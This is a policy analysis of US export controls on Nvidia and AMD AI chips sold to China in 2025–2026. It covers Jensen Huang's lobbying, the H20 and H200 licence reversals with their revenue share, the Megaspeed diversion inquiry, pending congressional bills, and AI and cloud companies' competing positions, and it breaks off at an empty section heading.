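After April 2025 Nvidia could no longer keep its Chinese business by redesigning chips. It needed licences, on which the President has the final say. Within eight months its chief executive, Jensen Huang, obtained two reversals from President Trump, first for the H20 and then for the much stronger H200. The Chinese government then kept out most of the chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

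### The dinner and the ban, April 2025

On 4 April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia promised more investment in American data centres. But on the same day officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence.

On 14 April Nvidia announced that it and its manufacturing partners planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. That figure was the value of equipment they expected to make and mostly sell, so the pledge cost Nvidia less than it seemed to. Nvidia gained nothing from it at first, and that same day officials told the company that the licence requirement would last indefinitely.

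### The H20 reversal and the 15% share

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20, and AMD soon received similar assurances about its MI308. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. The government expected the same share from AMD in return for its licences.

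Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected the 15% but that the company had paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports from the transcript that Teter said Nvidia would not pay unless the law required it. The company had a good case for refusing, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications.

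Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Nvidia's filing for the quarter to October 2025, puts H20 revenue under the new licences at about $50 million, so a 15% share would be only about $7.5 million. Before the ban, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than one quarter. The Chinese government caused much of the shortfall. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

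### The H200 approval and the rule of January 2026

Teter testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. Trump met Huang at the White House on 3 December and announced on 8 December that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This time the government would take 25%. According to Teter, Trump had considered figures from 5% to 25%, and Huang had told him 25% would make the sales unviable. Nvidia went on to sell chips on those terms, so Huang's warning was at least exaggerated.

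The H200 was a far larger concession than the H20. It uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so it is much better than the H20 at training models. Trump kept the ban on Blackwell, the next generation of chips.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell such chips to China case by case, where before it had been almost certain to refuse them. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

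| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

Officials probably set the October 2022 limits to catch Nvidia's A100, but they appear to have set the January 2026 limits to let through two existing products, one from Nvidia and one from AMD. AMD's MI325X falls less than 1% below the limit on total processing performance (TPP), and neither company had to redesign anything.

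The rule also required the exporter to certify that American customers would not face shortages. For each chip model, the combined processing performance of the chips it sent to China could be no more than half that of the chips it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they were shipped to China.

Sending the chips through the United States also made them subject to a tariff. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and that month, as Evans notes, Trump put a 25% duty on imports of the H200 and some other advanced chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the chips as being routed this way so that the government could collect the tariff. The 25% "share" is therefore legally an import duty, which avoids the constitutional ban that had made the H20 share so hard to enforce.

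### What the United States licensed and what China received

By July 2026 Washington had licensed H200 sales to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. That month it added ZTE, the telecoms company that BIS had fined in 2018 (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

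The Chinese government blocked the imports until August 2026 and then began to allow them case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

| Chip | US decision | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licences promised in July 2025 | About $50 million of sales by late October 2025 |
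| H200 | Sales approved in December 2025 | First mainland deliveries in August 2026, shipments stopped by November |
| Blackwell | Sales refused | No lawful sales |

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of chip sales to China for the latest quarter and said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. H200s were already piling up in Hong Kong, which would have been a sufficient reason to stop shipments.

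The $2.4 billion was a small sum for Nvidia, which had total revenue of $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026. Its forecast for the following quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. The company was telling investors not to count on the Chinese market while telling the government how much that market mattered. Both positions are defensible, because a cautious forecast protects a company from its shareholders if a licence fails to arrive. But the forecast also shows that Nvidia could thrive without the sales, at least for a while.

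### How Nvidia pressed its case

Registered lobbying is the form of influence that Congress and the public can see most easily. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter had helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) made this sound like Nvidia's own campaign, but the association also represents other chip companies with Chinese sales to protect, so Nvidia should not get all the credit or blame.

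Nvidia also did its own lobbying. Republican Senator Jim Banks told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of the 2025 defence bill. The figure is hard to check because American disclosure forms list a company's total lobbying spending and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent opposing any one bill.

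The spending was not exceptional by historical standards. Senator Heinz estimated that Toshiba spent more than $9 million on its campaign in the late 1980s, which would be over $20 million today.

Nvidia's access to senior officials was much more unusual. CBS's sources said that Teter spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. In 1978 an American coatings manufacturer met Defense officials about a single licence, and government auditors thought such meetings quite uncommon. Huang met Trump himself within days of each reversal. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with China.

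### Why the administration changed its mind

The sequence of meetings and announcements suggests that Huang persuaded Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, says that the H200 approval followed intense lobbying by Huang, citing the technology news site The Information. Access may have been necessary for the reversals, but it was plainly not enough. Huang had dinner with Trump's circle in April 2025 and promised a vast investment, but did not get his way, and he never won approval for Blackwell.

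Officials offered a different explanation in July 2025. Since April China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which car and weapons makers need, and the two governments had been negotiating over them in Geneva and London. Lutnick said of the H20, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip". These statements were hard to reconcile with the government's stated reason for the April restriction, which was the risk that China would use the chips in a supercomputer.

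Lutnick and Bessent had an interest in this account because it presented a favour to one company as a gain for the country. The account is still plausible, since the trade talks were the main thing that had changed between April and July. But China's response weakens it, because a government that had bargained hard for the H20 would not usually tell its companies to avoid the chip a few weeks later. Chinese negotiators may have cared more about getting Washington to treat export controls as negotiable than about the chip.

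Rare earths explain the H200 decision less well. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce on 30 October, more than five weeks before the approval. Trump may have wanted to protect the truce, and AsiaOne describes the H200 licences as part of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But Technopolis News calls the arrangement a deal between Huang and Trump. Teter's testimony fits that description better, because he recalled that Huang bargained with Trump over the percentage and that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury.

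Some officials also thought the sales were good policy. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the market to Huawei. Nvidia made the same argument, and Huang was still making it in April 2026, when he said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia may have convinced these officials, or they may have already agreed.

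AMD received much the same treatment as Nvidia, though its chief executive was less close to the President. This suggests that the administration was following a policy as well as doing Huang a favour, but AMD may just have benefited from terms that Huang negotiated. The trade talks probably explain most of the H20 decision. Huang had more influence on the H200 decision, although he lost the argument over price.

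### A licensing authority with a share of the sales

An export licensing authority has to decide whether a sale would harm national security. If the government also collects a percentage of the sale, it gives up that money whenever it refuses a license on those grounds.

If the 25% tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's Chinese sales in the latest reported quarter, the government would have collected about $600 million, roughly three times BIS's annual budget in 2023. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, so the government collects it even if China then leaves them in a Hong Kong warehouse.

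Yet the money goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so licensing officers gain nothing by approving H200 sales. It is also tiny compared with total federal revenue. Any pressure to approve sales is more likely to come from the President, who set the percentage himself and can point to the money it brings in.

There is some evidence of pressure on staff. Stanciuc cites a report in The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, pushed them to fast-track H200 licences. Two of the report's three sources said that in some cases he told them to approve exports over other departments' objections. The rules let Commerce do this, subject to appeal, so such an instruction is not necessarily improper, but it makes the review close to a formality. Nobody has shown that the revenue was Kessler's motive, and he may simply have been carrying out the President's decision.

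The way officials set the licence terms is more troubling. Teter said he helped negotiate them at Kessler's request. He sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, asked whether they could comply, and passed their proposed edits to the government. He then joined a call with American agencies about which terms the buyers would accept.

Officials need to know whether a licence condition will work. In 1976 they also accepted terms shaped by the buyer when Control Data sold China a computer, but the company had at least proposed keeping a technician on site for 18 months. Teter could not recall whether the H200 licences required follow-up inspections, and he knew of none inside China. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more, Teter could not say what figure the licences ended up using.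 He argued that cloud companies might refuse a licence that made them examine their smaller customers closely.

A charge also muddles the purpose of the control. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that an H200 in a Chinese data centre poses to the United States, and the government has no security reason to charge for a harmless chip. One could defend the tariff as a way to raise Chinese companies' costs while permitting the trade, though that defence would be stronger if the proceeds paid for inspections.

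The arrangement probably also weakens Washington's position with its allies. In 2024, when American officials were asking the Netherlands to give up sales for the sake of security, ASML's chief executive complained that American controls had become "economically motivated". Such requests are harder to make when Washington earns a quarter of the value of the chips it lets through.

### Huang's resignation and the chip-diversion inquiries

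On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned over a personal relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. This matters for policy because Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed since 2023 and had to judge whether it was a safe customer. Huang disputes the suspicion that the former executive is a Chinese asset, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026).

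Officials and Nvidia reacted quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. On 17 November Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Trump claimed credit, and the board cited US government input in saying that Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). If Trump did help, Huang owes his job partly to the person who decides which chips Nvidia may sell.

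A week later, Nvidia announced wider compliance programmes, as *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the day before Huang faced the House committees. Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track its processors for government audits.

### What Huang and Teter told Congress

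Huang testified in private to House committees on 1 December, Teter followed the next day, and Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Huang and Teter differed on who was responsible for following the export rules. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the committee chairman Brian Mast as saying that Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops". Teter said that no single executive was in charge and the sales, finance, legal and shipping departments shared the work.

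They also disagreed about when Huang learned that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. Teter said he ordered the block in October 2025, after an Nvidia team could not complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia, and that he told Huang right away. The team had heard the Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place, so the failed check did not prove that chips were missing. The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June, which Teter did not recall.

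Teter said Nvidia did not tell the US government about the October block or automatically warn all the server makers that use its chips. Nvidia sells many processors to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers. It often knows who the server maker's customer is, but has less idea who rents the machines after that. A customer Nvidia had blocked could therefore still have tried to buy the chips from a server maker that had not heard about the block.

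Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026). The department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Nothing made public by early December resembles Toshiba Machine's false licence applications.

Nvidia's view of smuggling changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In December 2026 he told the Senate he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Teter added that he had seen little sign of the Chinese military using the chips at scale, but this is weak evidence because he also said Nvidia had limited knowledge of how its Chinese customers used them.

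### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

The scandal helped two bills on AI chips that lawmakers had already moved to attach to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Senator Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same package includes the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. The administration already refuses those sales, so the act would mainly stop the President from offering Blackwell to China in a trade deal. A ban that began at the end of 2026 would last until at least the middle of 2028, when Blackwell would be an old product, as the H200 already was when Trump approved its sale to China.

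For other advanced chips, the act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. This power would probably be limited because, unless the final text provides another way to block a licence, Congress would have to pass a resolution that the President could veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The government would still have to show lawmakers each licence in advance, a requirement that might have drawn attention to the H200 terms before the chips left had it been in force.

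The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that could detect illegal diversion. Commerce could choose among several methods, such as auditing the buyer's stock or having a chip answer signals from known locations, so that the delay shows roughly how far away it is.

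In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to prepare, and that an earlier version set shorter deadlines. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence. The point about audits is sound even if that assumption is wrong.

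Nvidia's own tracking software was not yet adequate for tracking the H200 chips that Washington had licensed for China. Teter said that over 100,000 processors were enrolled in the software, Fleet Intelligence, about as many as one Chinese company's reported H200 allowance. He also said that it was poorly suited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Mills reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Nvidia had blocked the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, when it had White House support. But at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang appeared to back the new restrictions, and Banks asked him why he was now in favour after paying so many lobbyists to oppose the earlier bill. Huang probably had little choice, since he was answering questions about smuggling on national television, and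 Nvidia had already stopped the sales that the bills threatened most directly.

Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last consent the sponsors of all three bills needed. This was the first time he had signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

As of 5 December 2026, neither bill was law. The negotiators had agreed to put both into the final NDAA but had not published its text, and neither chamber had voted on it. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. Darrell West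 of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Senators had also voted to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear at a 17 December hearing on Nvidia's sales to China.

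## AI developers and cloud companies on both sides of the argument

In 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying to sell chips to China, some of its biggest customers supported a bill to give American buyers priority. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle buy AI chips in bulk and rent out computing power from data centres around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic need the chips to train and run their models.

What these companies want depends largely on which countries a rule covers. Limits on sales to China leave more chips for American buyers and hold back Chinese competitors, while limits on sales to Poland or Malaysia can stop an American cloud company from expanding there. The companies usually give security reasons for their positions on both. One way to judge those reasons is to check whether a company has given something up for its position, which is evidence that the company believes it, though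 not proof that the position is right.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) called it one of the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement according to which of three tiers a country was in. Close allies faced few restrictions, while China and other adversaries faced strict ones. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, could import only a limited number of chips.

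Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explains that, under an exemption for small orders, a buyer in the middle tier could order the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could also win approval to build abroad on easier terms. The deadline for both compliance and comments was 15 May 2025.

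### The cloud companies' objections

Oracle criticized the rule while it was still a draft. In December 2024, its executive vice president predicted that the rule would hand most of the world's advanced AI business to China (Glueck, 2024, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*). *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) then claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, citing only a newspaper article. That figure is hard to believe, since allies could still buy freely and the middle tier could buy up to its caps.

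Glueck made a better case on security standards. A cloud company that wanted the easier terms would have had to run its foreign data centres to a standard that the US government designed for its own most sensitive unclassified data. Thousands of commercial data centres did not meet that standard and had no other reason to. He accepted that officials should control the training of the most advanced models, and suggested watching the few sites large enough to do it, which use too much electricity to hide. Watching those sites would not have caught smugglers who collect chips in small lots. Glueck called fears of diversion unfounded, but by December 2026 even Nvidia's Jensen Huang believed that people were smuggling its chips into China.

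Microsoft changed its position within weeks. In January 2025 it was "confident" that it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). By 27 February, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (Microsoft, 2025), it was asking the new president to remove the caps. It said customers in the middle tier had begun to doubt that they could buy enough computing from American suppliers. That may be true, but Microsoft was also addressing a more receptive administration.

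Unlike Oracle, Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards. It argued that certified data centres would prevent chips from reaching China. Microsoft had already said it could comply. The standards would have cost it money, but they would have been harder for smaller cloud companies to meet.

Google joined the opposition on 13 March, when its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", though the company supported the rule's security goals. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the day it came out. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company was quick to praise Trump while criticizing the rule.

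### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI took a position between Anthropic's and the cloud companies'. In a submission of 13 March, its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025) proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one and ending the caps. Only countries that had failed to stop chips from leaking to China would stay in the middle tier.

OpenAI wanted stricter controls on China itself than those already in force. Lehane suggested extending them to chips used for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good answers. Nvidia's H20, which could still be sold freely to China that March, suited both uses. OpenAI also wanted the United States to organise global bans on Huawei's chips.

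OpenAI argued on security grounds that other countries should build on American AI, because the Chinese government could force Chinese companies to misuse theirs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released R1, a free model that competed with OpenAI's products, and Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". His proposal would have opened foreign markets to OpenAI while making it harder for DeepSeek to get chips. He described the world outside China and its few allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a term companies use in sales plans.

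Anthropic was the only one of the six to back the rule outright. In March it asked the government to restrict the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The government did so in April, and Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) then urged officials to keep the Diffusion Rule and lower the 1,700-chip exemption. Countries in the middle tier could get more chips by signing agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as early as 2027 and said the first nation to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

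The same document openly described a commercial benefit. Anthropic wrote that a shortage of chips was limiting American AI developers, with too few to build data centres both at home and abroad in the near term. It said the caps would ensure that the building took place "in America and by American firms". A developer that needs chips gains from such a rule even if the rule has no effect on Chinese weapons.

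Some of Anthropic's evidence was weak. It cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI to suggest that controls had slowed Chinese developers, but in that analysis the slowdown began in late 2021, about a year before the first general controls on AI chips. As an example of large-scale smuggling, Anthropic gave a South Korean case of 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost more than $23,000, so these can hardly have been advanced AI chips. A $390 million case in Singapore was more relevant, because Anthropic said that prosecutors there had alleged a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

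### Nvidia's charge against Anthropic

Nvidia singled out two other examples, in which smugglers had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed chips with live lobsters. It said American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales", Fortune reported. It also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia (NVDA) Blasts Anthropic's Support of AI Chip Export Limits* (2025).

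Both incidents happened, but the woman with the false bump was carrying about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, and Benzinga's *Nvidia Blasts Anthropic for Backing Stricter Chip Bans on China* describes the goods in the lobster shipment as computer display cards. The incidents showed that people smuggle electronics, which nobody disputed, but gave little evidence about AI chips. Anthropic replied only that it stood by its submission.

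That summer, Huang suggested that Anthropic wanted to keep AI for itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and Anthropic Boss Argue Once Again*. Amodei said he had never claimed anything of the kind. His denial addressed his motives, but not the narrower point that Anthropic could profit from the controls it recommended.

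### Why the rule fell in May 2025

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security. Oracle, Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. Law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that partner governments had also protested.

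The companies' arguments alone cannot explain why the rule was withdrawn. Biden's officials released it eight days after Glueck's January attack, and Trump's officials dropped it four months later after hearing much the same case. Trump had little reason to defend a rule that his predecessor had issued in his last week in office. He was also willing to overrule the industry, and had restricted Nvidia's H20 only a month earlier. But the cloud companies gave the new administration arguments for withdrawal that it could repeat in public, and only Anthropic, of the six companies, had argued for keeping the whole rule.

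In July, senators Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, asked the administration to preserve the old rule's incentives for companies to keep most of their computing in the United States. The administration had promised a replacement but was slow to produce one, and it did not formally repeal most of the old rule until 19 November 2026.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act changed the alliances because it concerned who would get scarce chips. Senator Jim Banks's bill would have required Nvidia and other chipmakers to fill American orders for advanced chips before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version of the defence bill had no such provision.

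The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they did too. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. Anthropic also backed the bill, while Google and Meta took no position.

The bill would have given Microsoft and Amazon priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. A clause in it would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without licences, as investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) points out. That would have made it easier for the two companies to equip their data centres abroad. Microsoft was supporting limits on Nvidia's exports to China nine months after asking Trump to remove the limits on its own foreign expansion. Both positions served its commercial interests, much as American toolmakers opposed controls on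 themselves and then asked for controls on their Dutch and Japanese rivals.

The bill was oddly designed as a security measure because it would have let H200 sales to China go ahead once every American buyer had enough chips. If those chips are dangerous in a Chinese data centre, they would be just as dangerous then. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would also restrict older chips that posed no threat. Both objections suggest that its main effect would have been on supply. Anthropic could reply that Chinese developers would still have had to wait for their chips, and that a delay matters if powerful AI is only a year or two away.

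In September, David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Part of the idea survived in the supply conditions that the January 2026 rule attached to H200 sales.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a Malaysian data centre and sending its work over the internet. American rules had concentrated on where chips went and who received them. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that, in guidance of May 2026, BIS confirmed that an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. This requirement did not cover renting chips in a data centre that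 somebody else owned.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rentals by controlling exports of the chips used for them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre can rent roughly 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, to Chinese customers without reaching the limit.

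An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work across sites, because linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers chips already abroad if the operator starts using them for such customers. Operators of data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

By then, Washington had licensed individual Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, more than 130 times the number that can be rented without a licence under the new rule. A licence could allow a larger rental too, so the policies do not strictly conflict. But an operator can cut off a rental customer within hours, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in China.

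Cloud companies with large Chinese customers lose some business under the rule, but it also helps American cloud companies. It exempts US-headquartered buyers from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, so a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for chips that Microsoft or Oracle can import at once. This is close to Microsoft's request in February 2025 for conditions on use and no caps on its own growth.

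That does not show that Microsoft obtained it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies that had spent years cultivating BIS and its advisory committees probably had less influence than usual. They can still comment until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster advises its clients to focus on the 12 million limit and how officials decide which data centres are linked.

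The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would bring remote access itself under the 2018 export control act. Officials now apply export controls to existing data centres by treating a new use of a chip as a new transfer. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of their claims about past rentals contestable, and a cloud company could challenge them in court. If the bill passed, the company would lose most of its argument, and Commerce could require licences for renting out computing power as it now does for selling a machine.

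AI developers sell remote access too, because their customers use models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to advanced AI models and treated giving someone access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called both steps novel. The order applied to Anthropic's models, and Just Security found no clear reason why officials had singled out the company. Some observers suspected a link to the Department of War's February decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In its 2025 comment, Anthropic had recommended export restrictions on certain model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), presumably for its competitors' models as well as its own.

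### Which companies have accepted a cost

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. It already barred customers in China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that Chinese companies were getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or help the intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive discussed the lost revenue with the Financial Times. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) said the loss could be hundreds of millions of dollars and that no other major American AI company had publicly imposed such a ban.

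The figure seems to be the company's own, and the ban also benefited Anthropic by keeping a leading model away from companies that build competing ones. But Anthropic gave up those customers without being legally required to, which is good evidence that its concern about China is sincere and weakens Nvidia's charge.

Anthropic is still open to the charge of self-interest, because its advice on chips costs other companies money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei called the plan to sell H200s to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison was overblown, since most buyers of an H200 want it for ordinary business. Nvidia would have lost revenue by refusing those sales, and Anthropic might have found chips easier to get.

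| Company | Main security argument | Commercial gain from its position | Cost it has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | China must not be first to build powerful AI | More chips, weaker Chinese competitors | Sales to Chinese-owned companies |
| OpenAI | Other countries should build on American AI | Open markets, weaker Chinese competitors | None in its 2025 proposals |
| Microsoft | Certified data centres keep chips from China | Foreign growth, priority for chips | Security standards it could already meet |
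| Amazon | None made publicly on the GAIN AI Act | Priority for chips | None known |
| Oracle | Caps would drive buyers to China | Foreign growth | None known |
| Google | Heavy burdens would weaken American companies | Foreign growth | None known |

Oracle and Google may well have been right that the Diffusion Rule was too broad, but they gave up nothing by taking that position. Amazon did not even risk a public dispute with Nvidia, its supplier. Microsoft took that risk and offered to accept security standards that Oracle thought ruinous. Judged by what each company was willing to risk or give up, Microsoft ranks second, some way behind Anthropic.

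Nvidia's position, like Oracle's, matches its commercial interest. It says that America gains when Chinese developers depend on American chips, and acting on that belief means selling more chips. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, but a supplier that suspects a customer of diverting chips has legal reasons to stop anyway.

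## Do sales to a rival preserve a lead or give it away?

Nvidia and its supporters in government argue that revenue from selling AI chips to China pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead, that a ban gives Huawei a market in which to grow, and that Washington gains leverage when Chinese developers depend on American chips. Even if all three claims are true, a sale preserves the American lead only if these benefits outweigh the computing power it gives China.

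### What Nvidia's research would lose without China

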